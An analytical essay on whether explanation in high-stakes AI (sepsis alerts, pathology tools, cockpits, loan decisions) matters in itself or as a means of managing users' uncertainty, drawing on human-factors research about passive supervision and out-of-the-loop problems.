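# Whether transparency and explanation are ends in themselves for users of high-stakes AI, or means to managing uncertainty

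## The question and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Interest is strongest in medicine, aviation, criminal justice and other high-stakes work, where a professional makes the decision and an AI system supplies a prediction or recommendation. Researchers disagree about what the explanation is for. Some think the professional ought to have it whether or not it serves some further purpose. Others see it as a tool, mainly for judging when to follow the system, in which case another tool might do the job better.

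### A warning about sepsis

A physician on a hospital ward sees a warning that one of her patients is likely to develop sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment can save the patient's life. If the warning is false, she uses antibiotics, blood tests and time on someone who did not need them.

Many American physicians are in this position. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which 731 US hospitals were using in August 2025 according to its maker, Epic Systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and set the alarm threshold in each at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Among the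 encounters that crossed the threshold, the share involving sepsis ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems. Most warnings were therefore false, but they were still informative. In Michigan, where the share was 13%, about 4% of all the encounters studied involved sepsis, so a warning roughly tripled the probability.

The physician may not know the mechanism, meaning how the model turns her patient's chart into a number. She may lack a reason, meaning something about this patient that suggests sepsis. Or she may not know whether this warning is one of the true ones. She could learn one of these without learning the others. The whole formula would not tell her whether the patient is septic, and a track record of one true warning in four would give her odds but no reason.

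Clinicians differ on how much they want to know about an alert's logic. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who worked with a different sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). None of them fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed thresholds. They did not think that knowing its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They relied on experience with the alert, colleagues' endorsements and validation studies, and one emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled his or her own. The clinicians interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* did want to learn which factors the predictions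 used. They asked for this as education before the hospital switched the alert on, so the two groups may disagree less than it seems. Both sets of interviews record what clinicians believe about their own decisions, and explanations may affect those decisions differently from how they expect.

### Opacity, complexity and transparency

Opacity is a person's inability to see or follow how a system reached its output. It depends on who is looking. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a model may be opaque to a physician but readable to the engineer who built it. Complexity is a property of the system itself and only one source of opacity. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone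 with the list of weights could follow that calculation, but the model was proprietary, and secrecy can make even simple arithmetic opaque to an outsider. The second version uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, and even a reader with the complete file would struggle to follow how it reached its output.

Transparency is the availability of information about how a system works or how it reached an output. The word has many other uses. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven, including telling consumers how a company collects their data and giving other researchers enough detail to reproduce a system's performance. The term "explanation" is narrower and means an account, given to a person, of why the system produced a particular output. A vendor could publish all its code without explaining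 to a physician why a warning appeared on her screen. The screen could also show her a list of reasons that misdescribes what the model did.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature-based explanation would tell her which of the patient's measurements did most to raise the score. TREWS has one. Its page lists the measurements in the model and puts a star beside the most important, which the developers identified by replacing each value in turn with the population average and recording how far the predicted risk moved. For a model *f* and a patient with measurements *x*, the importance of measurement *j* is

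|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*ⱼ set to its average)|.

Suppose the model puts a patient's risk at 60%. It would put the risk at 35% if the patient had an average level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and at 55% if the patient had an average heart rate. Lactate then scores 25 points and heart rate 5, so lactate would get a star before heart rate. SHAP and LIME, two common methods of the same family, also summarise how much each variable raised or lowered a prediction. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, neither method establishes a causal relationship or corrects biased training data.

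An example-based explanation would show the physician earlier patients with similar records and their outcomes. A counterfactual explanation would identify a change in the record that would have prevented the alarm, such as a lactate of 1.8 instead of 3.9. This describes the model's behavior, so she cannot infer from it that lowering the lactate would treat the infection. Mei and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual explanation for a refused loan. It exposes discrimination if the refusal was based on a legally protected characteristic, and gives the applicant grounds to accept the decision as sound if it was based on a poor credit history.

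Developers can add any of these to a model that nobody can read. Alternatively, they can build a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of symptoms with points for each, where the calculation is its own explanation. An explanation added afterwards ("post-hoc" in the literature) may not be fully faithful, meaning that it may not fully match what the model computed. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a completely faithful and understandable explanation would make the opaque model readable, so any explanation that falls short of that must leave something out or get something wrong. They add that approximate explanations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary. For the physician, this means they are least accurate for patients whose scores lie close to the alarm line, the patients she is most likely to be unsure about.

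### Confidence, calibration and reliance

Model confidence is the probability a system assigns to its output being correct. Calibration is agreement between the system's stated confidence and how often its outputs are correct. If a system issues 100 sepsis warnings, each with 80% confidence, it is calibrated at that level if 80 of those patients develop sepsis and badly overconfident if only 50 do.

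Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients by risk. A model that gave every septic patient 90% and everyone else 80% would rank them perfectly, yet none of the patients at 80% would have sepsis. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* points out that a model can tell high-risk from low-risk patients reasonably well and still mislead clinicians about the size of the risk. A score out of 100 is also not necessarily a probability. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so at those thresholds a score of 30 would have set off the alarm in Michigan but not at Emory.

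Even with perfect calibration, the physician doesn't know whether her patient is among the 80 or the 20. Zhang and Hußmann call this doubt on the physician's part "output uncertainty" in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty* (2021).

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. At Oregon Health & Science University, where 26% of warnings were correct, a physician who believed 100 warnings would overrely about 74 times, and one who dismissed them all would underrely about 26 times. An explanation, or any other aid, reduces a physician's total errors only if it helps her treat true warnings differently from false ones. A general rise or fall in her trust only trades one kind of error for the other. Both terms also depend on how the case turned out, so a sensible decision can count as an error. A blood test for a patient with a one-in-four chance of sepsis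 may be good medicine, even though most such tests will find nothing.

### Four claims about the value of explanation

People who say that explanation matters may be making any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Applied to the sepsis warning | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation is valuable in itself | The physician should have the reasons even if she would decide exactly the same without them and nobody would be better off | Philosophical argument; results about the quality of decisions do not touch it |
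| Explanation is part of something valuable, such as responsible judgement | If she starts treatment without grasping the grounds for the warning, she has not exercised judgement, however well the patient does | A convincing case of responsible judgement without such a grasp, for instance when she relies on a laboratory test whose workings she cannot follow |
| Explanation is a means that nothing can replace | Only an account of the model's reasons lets her sort true warnings from false ones | Another aid that sorts them equally well |
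| Explanation is a means that other things can replace | A track record, a confidence figure or a different design of the system might serve her as well or better | Repeated failure of the alternatives to match what explanation achieves |

Only the two claims about means can contradict each other, and only when they concern the same goal. Someone can consistently hold that explanation is valuable in itself and that a confidence figure would do more to prevent errors. Someone can also hold that explanation is replaceable for catching false alarms but not for letting a patient contest her treatment.

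Authors rarely label their claims this way, but their wording often shows which kind they are making. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), hold that explainable AI "will be essential" if users are to understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems, which makes explanation an irreplaceable means. Zhang and Hußmann treat transparency and explanation as replaceable means, possible building blocks among others. Mei and colleagues are harder to classify. Their ideal is transparency that equips people to decide "rationally, autonomously, and confidently" whether a system deserves trust. They could mean that having such information is part of deciding autonomously, which would make explanation a component of what they value, or that explanation is a tool for reaching such decisions.

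### Whose need is at issue

The physician is an end user because she works with the system and makes or carries out the decision. Her patient is an affected person, someone others make decisions about. Developers build and repair the system, and regulators judge whether it meets legal and safety requirements. A claim that holds for one of these groups may not hold for another.

The first Epic sepsis model, for example, used antibiotic orders among its predictors, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely reasons for its poor performance. A physician who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based partly on that order may only reflect her own suspicion. Physicians interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) complained that the Epic alert often arrived shortly after they had diagnosed sepsis and begun treatment.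 Their complaint fits this explanation, though the interviews cannot establish the cause. A feature list with antibiotics near the top would help a developer by revealing a fault to repair. It would help the physician at the bedside less, because she cannot retrain the model and would benefit more from an earlier warning.

When a loan is refused, the applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. A counterfactual explanation provides that even if the prediction was correct. The loan officer wants to know whether the prediction was correct, which the same explanation may not show. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, came to draw similar distinctions between groups. Its slides for a National Academies presentation separate developers, who use explanations to refine a system, from end users and from policymakers and regulators.

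### How explanation became a research goal

Early AI systems worked mostly by logical inference over symbols and could print a trace of their steps, which could be used to build explanations. Machine-learning methods then outperformed these systems, but used internal representations that people could not read. Zhang and Hußmann write that the current wave of explanation research started among AI and machine-learning researchers, who focused on algorithms for producing explanations, and that users' needs received attention only later. Developers also had a practical interest in explanations, since a model they cannot inspect is hard to debug.

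DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst. They define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They imagine this user asking "Why did you do that?" but also "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?", and giving reasons is only one way to answer the last two. They also wanted psychological experiments that compared people who received explanations with people who did not, measuring each user's satisfaction, mental model of the system, task performance and appropriate trust. Although the programme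 did the most to make explanation a goal, it justified explanation as a means, and its experiments could show that explanations did not help.

European law also encouraged work on explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people rights concerning automated decisions, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits these rights with helping to set off exponential growth in explanation methods. Afroogh and colleagues say the regulation enshrines a "right to explanation". Mei and colleagues are more guarded, saying that lawyers and engineers had to speculate about what its demand for "meaningful information" required.

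Recent assessments of explainable AI are more favorable when they judge the available techniques than when they examine whether those techniques help people. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of methods, finds "significant success" and many powerful techniques, but acknowledges that researchers still lack reliable measures for comparing them. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a keyword search of 18,254 papers that found 128, or 0.7%, with an evaluation involving people. Such a search will miss some, and a paper that only proposes an algorithm need not include a user study, but the count would have to be many times too low to change the conclusion that these evaluations are rare. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) criticize many of the existing evaluations. They write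 that most studies survey users about the new explanation and about having none, and they expect almost any explanation to do better than none on most measures.

Some critics also doubt the field's foundations. Drexel University's *Professor Rosina Weber and Co-Authors' Call to Action* summarises an *AI Magazine* article in which Weber and three co-authors argue that researchers have not agreed on the field's scope or definitions, and that some of the motives behind the research are questionable. Afroogh and colleagues go furthest, judging post-hoc explanation of complex models by DARPA's aim of well-founded user trust. They conclude that it has mostly helped developers with debugging, although DARPA meant it for end users. (A page later they say that it serves none of these groups well, which is hard to reconcile with the first finding.) They would keep the tools for technical analysis and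 have qualified experts verify and certify a system's outputs, so that a physician could rely on a warning much as she relies on a drug whose mechanism pharmacologists do not fully understand.

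## The view that users' uncertainty, not opacity, is the core problem

Zhang and Hußmann made their case in a short position paper, with examples but no experiment of their own. They ask why anyone needs transparency and explanations in AI at all. They accept that opacity hampers the engineers who develop a model and the regulators who check it against the rules, but they doubt that it is what troubles the pilots or physicians who use the finished system.

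### The argument

The argument begins with the kind of problem people use AI for. A programmer can write a payroll program because pay and tax rules determine what each employee should receive. Nobody can write down such rules for diagnosing a patient or predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, and human experts rely partly on experience and gut feeling. According to Zhang and Hußmann, AI can do what conventional programming cannot on these problems. They therefore define AI, for their purposes, as computer systems that can appropriately handle problems subject to uncertainty. The outputs are then uncertain too, because some will be wrong and the user does not know which.

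On this account, AI differs from the other machines a physician uses because she is unsure whether its output is correct. Zhang and Hußmann call opacity and complexity "major contributing factors" to this uncertainty, though they do not explain how. Presumably, a physician is less likely to notice that a sepsis warning is false if she cannot see that the model ignored her patient's recent surgery. Zhang and Hußmann object to treating opacity as the root of the problem because designers who do so will try to make the system more readable and miss other ways of helping users cope with its errors.

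They support this with two examples. The average driver has no idea how her car's braking system works, however complex it is. She does not care, because she can be sure that the car will slow down when she presses the pedal and that the brakes will stay off when she doesn't. The second example is a program that sorts email into folders by a few explicit rules about sender, keywords and time. The user can read every rule and work out why each message went where it did, but a few rules will not fully capture how she would sort the messages herself. A rule that files everything containing "invoice" under Accounts will also catch a friend's joke about an invoice. To be certain that nothing is misfiled, she has to go through the folders.

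So the opaque brakes cause the driver no trouble, but the user still has to check the transparent email sorter. Zhang and Hußmann also cite two experiments in which showing people the model's confidence helped them decide when to follow the model, and explanations did not. They don't rule out systems that make a recommendation and explain it. But they want designers to find out when such systems are appropriate before adopting them by default, partly because they think these systems turn the user into a passive supervisor.

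### Trust, predictability and confidence

Trust calibration is one of several neighbouring problems that researchers had already named. It means trying to reduce both overreliance and underreliance by changing how users respond to a system's errors, mostly through explanations, without changing the errors themselves. Managing output uncertainty, as Zhang and Hußmann understand it, also includes changing the system so that a wrong output does less damage or is easier to repair. An email program that left a copy of every sorted message in the inbox for a day would do this, even though the user's trust in its sorting would be no better calibrated. Zhang and Hußmann also avoid the word "trust" because it has many meanings and invites misleading comparisons with trust between people.

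A system can be predictable and still leave its user uncertain. Someone who needs a six knows that a fair die will give her one in about a sixth of her throws over many throws, but she doesn't know what the next throw will be. Similarly, an email sorter can follow its rules exactly and still misfile messages. Users can also be confident in a system whose output they can't predict. Most people couldn't predict what a calculator will display for 4,817 × 6,093, but they trust the answer.

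Zhang and Hußmann also separate output uncertainty from model confidence, because a user can remain in doubt whatever the system's confidence score. The two are harder to separate in practice. A physician who knew that a model was well calibrated would have little doubt about a warning with 99% confidence, and Zhang and Hußmann acknowledge that confidence scores may help in some situations. But such scores are very hard to calibrate, according to Zhang's doctoral dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025).

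Studying the die further would not help a woman who needs a six, but she can still decide how much to bet on the throw. Designers of AI systems can similarly decide how much to stake on an uncertain outcome.

### Errors the user can catch, repair or afford

Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, proposed three features of a design that manages output uncertainty successfully:

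- Detectability: users can notice errors with reasonable effort. A rare and complex task may justify a long check, but errors in frequent, simple tasks should be obvious at once.
- Correctability: users can put errors right with reasonable effort, which means almost none if errors are frequent and the task is simple. Ideally the system learns from the corrections.
- Non-criticality: the user's success does not depend on any single output being correct. An error that nobody notices should not have severe consequences, and ideally the system is useful even when its output is partly wrong.

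One of the systems they cite is Rapid Assisted Visual Search (RAVS), a tool for pathologists. After surgery for cancer of the large intestine, a pathologist examines the removed lymph nodes. Tumour cells there can mean that the cancer has spread, in which case the patient is a candidate for further treatment. The images are enormous and the search is tedious. RAVS shows the pathologist an overview of the tissue and then directs her to several areas that its model flags as possibly cancerous. Söderlund Leifler (2022) writes in *AI can help doctors work faster* that the pathologist considers the sample free of cancer if she sees none in those areas. She can ignore the suggestions at any point and examine all the tissue as usual.

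Suppose the model marks an area of healthy tissue. The pathologist detects the error by looking at the cells, as she normally does, and doesn't need to know the model's reasons. She corrects it by moving on. The error is not critical, because it takes only a few seconds of her time.

A tumour that the model fails to mark is much more dangerous. She can find it only by searching the unmarked tissue, and if she doesn't, the patient may go without treatment. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developers tuned the model specifically to avoid such misses, which usually means accepting more false marks. This makes misses rarer but no less dangerous. Martin Lindvall, one of the tool's developers, told Söderlund Leifler that most users ignore the suggestions at first and use them more as they gain confidence. Presumably, they also come to search less of the unmarked tissue.

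Lindvall kept the pathologist in charge because nobody can foresee all the errors. Models of this kind can malfunction when a laboratory buys its dyes from a different manufacturer, cuts the tissue to a different thickness or has dust on the scanner glass, and he expects that developers may yet discover other causes. In *Rapid Assisted Visual Search*, Lindvall and Lundström (2021) evaluated the tool with six pathologists and report that it reduced the time needed while maintaining quality. This shows that the design can work, but the six pathologists may never have met the rare case in which the model misses a tumour.

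According to Zhang and colleagues, current work on explainable AI addresses only detectability. A list of the features behind a diagnosis may help a physician see that the diagnosis is wrong, but it does not give her a better one or make the consequences less severe if she misses the error. They doubt that explanations ensure even detection when, for example, a hiring manager has to review a long stream of applications that a system has already assessed. Their example of correctability is SMILY, a search tool that finds medical images similar to a given one. If it returns images similar in the wrong respect, the physician can crop her picture to the part she means or move a slider to give a clinical concept more weight.

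The claim is most plausible for explanations attached to a finished recommendation. In the email example, an explanation does help with correction, because a user who sees that a message went to Accounts because of the word "invoice" knows which rule to change. A physician cannot rewrite a sepsis model, but its feature list could help her notice a mistyped lactate value and correct the chart. Explanation can therefore serve correctability too, provided the user can act on what she learns.

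### What four pilots worried about

The same researchers, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, also asked users about their concerns. Their 2021 paper *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* reports interviews with four experienced pilots. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and two of these also regularly tested passenger aircraft. The fourth was a former airline pilot. They averaged 9,230 flying hours each. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half and covered cooperation between crew members, existing cockpit automation and attitudes to AI. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the pilots' statements into themes.

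The pilots worried most that AI could not cope with the complexity of flying. Procedures cover most events, but in an unusual situation a captain may have to depart from them, and the pilots doubted that AI would have the judgement to do this. They feared that in such situations it would add to their workload, with inappropriate alerts to dismiss and information to enter. One recalled a project whose engineers wanted to prevent the aircraft from entering forbidden areas. He insisted that the system should only warn the pilot, because the mission might require flying into one. The trustworthiness of AI, the theme that included requests for explanation, came up less often.

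These answers are clearer evidence against opacity as the main worry than for output uncertainty. A pilot who expects an assistant to fail in an emergency has little doubt that its output will be wrong or useless. He wants to be able to ignore it, which is closer to a demand for non-criticality. Zhang moved in this direction in his dissertation, where he argues that a mistake by the AI should ideally have only minor consequences for the user, and that where this is impossible, the user should be able to judge whether the consequences of a poor output are acceptable in the situation.

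The pilots did want explanations, especially when a system suggested something they had not expected. One said he would need to understand why the system's suggestion differed from his own judgment before he could accept or overrule it. But the interviews also include an example of checking without explanation. A pilot monitoring the hydraulic pressure checks whether the reading is in the green range, without asking himself whether 270 bar is correct.

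Four interviews are too few to show how common a worry is. None of the four interviewees was a serving airline pilot, and test pilots spend much of their time with systems that do not yet work properly, which may incline them to think about failure. How often a subject comes up is also a poor measure of its importance, since it depends on the questions, and a pilot might rarely mention explanations because he takes them for granted. The researchers are confident that a larger sample would have produced similar results because all four shared the main concern, but agreement among four people with such similar careers is weak evidence for that.

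Pilots' organisations give opacity more weight. In December 2025 the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations issued a joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, which calls "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance. It also asks that pilots be able to see how a system selected the options it presents and how confident it is in them. The two organisations represent far more than four pilots, but their paper is a political statement that also deals with certification and liability. It does not indicate which of these two kinds of information a pilot in the cockpit would miss more.

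### Somebody understood the brakes

A driver doesn't need to know how her brakes work because other people do. UN Regulation No 13-H, published on EUR-Lex, covers the brakes of passenger cars and light vans and has an annex of special safety requirements for complex electronic control systems. A British proposal of May 2026 to amend the annex would require documentation, supported by analysis, of how the system behaves when a fault occurs, and would let the technical service that assesses the vehicle inspect the analytical approach (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Engineers and inspectors can therefore understand brakes that are opaque to the driver, and her certainty may depend on their understanding. If the developers of a large neural network cannot follow how it reaches its outputs, nobody can give its users the same kind of assurance.

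Zhang and Hußmann can reply that they are writing about end users, that the driver herself still needs no explanation, and that they expressly allow for different considerations for developers and regulators. This is fair, but it narrows their conclusion. A physician's problem may be uncertainty about the model's output, but she may have that problem because the model is opaque to the people who should have checked it for her. Whether they could check it well enough by testing alone is a separate dispute.

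Brakes differ from most AI systems in other ways. Everyone agrees on what brakes should do, and the driver finds out at once whether they worked. A physician may wait days to learn whether a sepsis warning was correct. Either difference might help explain why the driver is untroubled, so the example is consistent with Zhang and Hußmann's account but doesn't establish it.

### How much transparency contributes

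The email sorter shows that transparency is not enough to remove the user's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that transparency is unnecessary. To show that, one would have to compare the sorter with another that makes the same mistakes by hidden rules. Suppose each misfiles ten of 200 messages a day. If the rules are hidden, the user has to look through all 200 to find the ten. If she can read the rules, she may realise that most errors will occur among messages that match two rules at once. If there are 30 such messages and they include eight of the ten errors, she can catch those eight by checking 30 messages instead of 200.

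Zhang and Hußmann can accept all this, since they should expect it if opacity is a contributing factor. The brakes, which they could cite as a case of certainty without transparency, are weak evidence about whether users of a fallible system can do without transparency, because brakes hardly ever fail. RAVS is a better example for them because its model is fallible, yet pathologists can deal with many of its errors without following its reasoning, by judging the marked tissue themselves. A physician cannot check a prediction of sepsis next week in the same way by looking at her patient. Understanding the system would probably remove more of a user's uncertainty in some tasks than in others, and only experiments can show how much it would remove in each and whether something else would remove more.

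### The risk of a thesis that cannot be false

If a user dislikes a model because she cannot see how it works, or because she worries about bias or out-of-date training data, a defender of the thesis can say that she is really uncertain about the model's outputs. If every complaint can be reinterpreted this way, the thesis is true by definition and of no use to designers.

Zhang and Hußmann's definition of output uncertainty is narrow enough to avoid this, since it covers only doubt about correctness. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues loosened the definition to include doubt about whether an output is "a desired output". Where a question has no clear right answer, they count an output as an error if the user would have disagreed with it after doing the task herself. Their example is deciding whether a scientific paper is worth publishing, on which reviewers may reasonably differ. Many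 high-stakes decisions are partly of this kind, so there was a reason for the change. But almost any complaint about an output can be rephrased as doubt about whether it is desired. The looser definition also makes the user's own judgement the standard, so a reviewer prejudiced against a certain kind of paper will find an "error" whenever the system's output does not reflect that prejudice.

The best defence is to keep to the narrow definition, because that makes the thesis testable. If the thesis is right, a user who already knows that an output is correct should have little use for an explanation of it. For a user who is unsure, an aid that explains nothing should work as well as an explanation if it resolves as much doubt. The pilots' answers fit this reading, though they come from only four interviews. The pilots wanted reasons mainly when a suggestion surprised them and they had cause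 to doubt it.

### Correct outputs on improper grounds

Suppose a loan officer knows that a model has correctly predicted that an applicant will default. She then learns that the model relied on the applicant's ethnicity. She has no doubt about the prediction, but she has good reason to object to using it. A judge could likewise object to an accurate forecast of reoffending that relied on the defendant's religion.

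Part of this objection concerns correctness after all. A model that relies on ethnicity will probably be wrong about many other applicants, so its grounds in one case are evidence about whether its other outputs are correct. But this doesn't address a ground that predicts well and is still improper. Zhang and Hußmann could reply that the wrong is done to the applicant, while their concern is the user's difficulties. But the user here is the loan officer, who makes the decision and may have to answer for it. Zhang and Hußmann also present their approach as necessary for overcoming barriers to AI that concern "safety, ethics and social justice", so they can't easily leave the matter to others.

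A better answer for them is that the loan officer needs assurance that the model does not use improper grounds, which an audit could provide without an explanation in every case. But the auditors would still have to find out what the model relies on, and its opacity would hinder them even if all its outputs were correct.

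## The argument that explaining recommendations makes people passive supervisors

A physician who only wants to know whether a sepsis warning is correct may still ask for the reasons behind it, because they could help her check it. Zhang and Hußmann object to this use of explanations because they think people are bad at checking a machine's finished work, and showing them the reasons still leaves them with that job.

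### The steps of the argument

Zhang and Hußmann made the argument in their position paper, and Zhang and colleagues developed it later the same year. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Designers build a system that produces a finished output, such as a diagnosis or a credit decision, without the user's help.
2. Some of the outputs are wrong, and the designers leave the user to catch them.
3. People are bad at catching a system's errors when they take no part in the task, even if they are motivated.
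4. An explanation makes the checking easier but gives the user no part in the task.
5. A system that explains its outputs therefore still depends on people for something they do badly.

The argument is against recommendation-centric support, in which the AI proposes a finished decision and the user accepts or rejects it. Zhang and Hußmann call such designs algorithm-centred because the user's job is to make up for the algorithm's shortcomings. They add that designers often have to limit the automation so that a person can supervise it, which makes it perform worse than it could. Following the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, they prefer to start from the user's task and look for places where AI can help. This leads to process-oriented support, in which the AI helps with the steps of the user's own decision-making.

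Zhang and Hußmann criticize designers who concentrate on explanations and so take for granted that the system should produce the whole output by itself. They say there is nothing wrong with demanding explanations. Explanations do not themselves make anyone passive. If a hospital removed the list of important measurements from its sepsis alert, the physician would have the same task with less information.

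### Deciding twice

Zhang and colleagues say that users of recommendation-centric support reason backward. A physician who sees a diagnosis starts from it and looks for facts that might justify it. In forward reasoning, she would start from the fever, blood pressure and laboratory results and work towards a diagnosis.

A user who is responsible for a decision has to work through it herself before she can accept or reject the system's answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decision is "in effect made twice", once by the system and once by the user, with little benefit from the combination. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his workload.

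Deciding twice can be useful. When two pathologists examine the same slide separately, each may notice something the other missed. But this works best when the second opinion is independent of the first. A physician who starts with the system's answer may look mainly for facts that fit it, so she does much of the work of a second opinion but gets less of the benefit.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of support for forward reasoning is Wrangler, a tool for cleaning up data tables. It suggests changes based on what the user is doing, and she can edit or ignore them. Since she knows what she was trying to do, she will usually notice when a suggestion does not fit. Another example is a translation tool in which the user corrects a machine translation and the program retranslates the affected parts. Because the user starts from a machine's draft, at least some of her reasoning runs backward.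 Zhang and colleagues say that a forward-reasoning design should sometimes allow for backward reasoning too, and they cite a study in which clinicians wanted explanations when the system departed from their expectations.

### The evidence from control rooms and cockpits

The claim that people supervise badly comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls had taken over the routine work. The operators had to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. She gave several reasons why they would struggle:

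- Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
- Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be an inexperienced one when he has to take over.
- Operators need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.
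- If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no adequate standard by which to judge the computer's decisions. Bainbridge calls his task impossible.

People who take no part in a task have trouble noticing and correcting an automated system's errors, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explicitly include people who accept or reject a computer's actions. One of their examples is the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit. The crew, who were relying on an automatic warning that failed to sound, had not checked the flaps and slats themselves and tried to take off with them in the wrong position.

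Kaber and Endsley also ran an experiment on how to share a task between a person and a computer. Thirty university students played a simulation in which boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre, and had to set priorities because they could not eliminate them all. The researchers divided the task into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and compared ten ways of allocating these jobs, from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, and the student had to take manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions about its state.

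After the computer failed, students regained control more slowly if they had been lining up boxes in advance for it to process than if they had been eliminating boxes themselves. This supports the claim that people lose touch with a task when they stop carrying it out. But in one of the arrangements with slow recovery, students generated and selected all the options and the computer only executed the plan, yet they were still out of the loop when it failed. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the present state of the system.

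Other results fit the passive-supervisor argument even less well. Students understood their priorities and progress better when the computer selected the options or helped to select them, which Kaber and Endsley attribute to the lighter workload. Students let the most boxes through when they did everything by hand. Endsley's talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, summarised this research as showing that automation hinders people in normal conditions when it helps them generate strategies, as decision support systems do. This poses a problem for process-oriented support, which often provides this kind of help.

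The experiment is therefore mixed evidence for making users more active. Kaber and Endsley's paper reports the direction of the differences but not their size, and we may learn little about experienced professionals from ten minutes of a simple game. None of the arrangements included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have helped.

### From control rooms to single recommendations

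Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention is weak evidence about a physician who receives a sepsis warning. The limit applies to people like plant operators, who may watch a steady display for hours, waiting for something to go wrong. The physician has one case in front of her and a signal that it needs attention, and she may have examined the patient that morning.

The sepsis model also fails far too often to make her complacent, a problem Kaber and Endsley associate with highly reliable automation. Most of its warnings are false, so the more obvious danger is that she will dismiss a true one. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as a system becomes more reliable. If this holds for AI recommendations, the passive-supervisor argument should apply most to good systems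 and least to the poor ones that many professionals have today.

The argument does apply when the sepsis model gives no alert. At the threshold that Wong and colleagues used, the model missed 40% of sepsis cases. A physician who comes to rely on the alerts may look less carefully for sepsis in patients without one, much as the crew at Detroit relied on their warning. Explaining the alerts would not help her with these patients, because there is no alert to explain.

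The number of cases matters too. Zhang and colleagues concede that an explanation may help someone notice an error in an individual case, but their hiring manager reviews a long stream of cases, as does a caseworker who approves 200 files a day. Bainbridge's points about skills and standards apply more widely, because a physician can lose the ability to diagnose without ever monitoring a display.

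### AI agents that work for long stretches

The older research fits AI agents better than it fits single recommendations. An agent takes a long series of actions towards a goal, such as changing a computer program and testing the result, while its user waits or does something else. She may have to step in after the agent has worked for an hour without her. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, warns that intelligent agents that work independently but still need supervision may make Endsley's conundrum worse. *Human control of AI systems* argues that the out-of-the-loop problem is more urgent with AI because AI can take on more complex tasks. A blog essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who monitor agents.

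These extrapolations from older automation make the argument more relevant but don't confirm it. Measurements of how closely people review their agents' work would be better evidence, but they would be easy to misread. A programmer who approves 95 of an agent's 100 actions without looking may be supervising very well if the five she examines are the ones that could delete data, but she probably isn't if she chose them at random. If the passive-supervisor argument is right, she will catch a smaller share of serious errors as the agent becomes more reliable and works longer without her. Counting her approvals would not show whether this happens.

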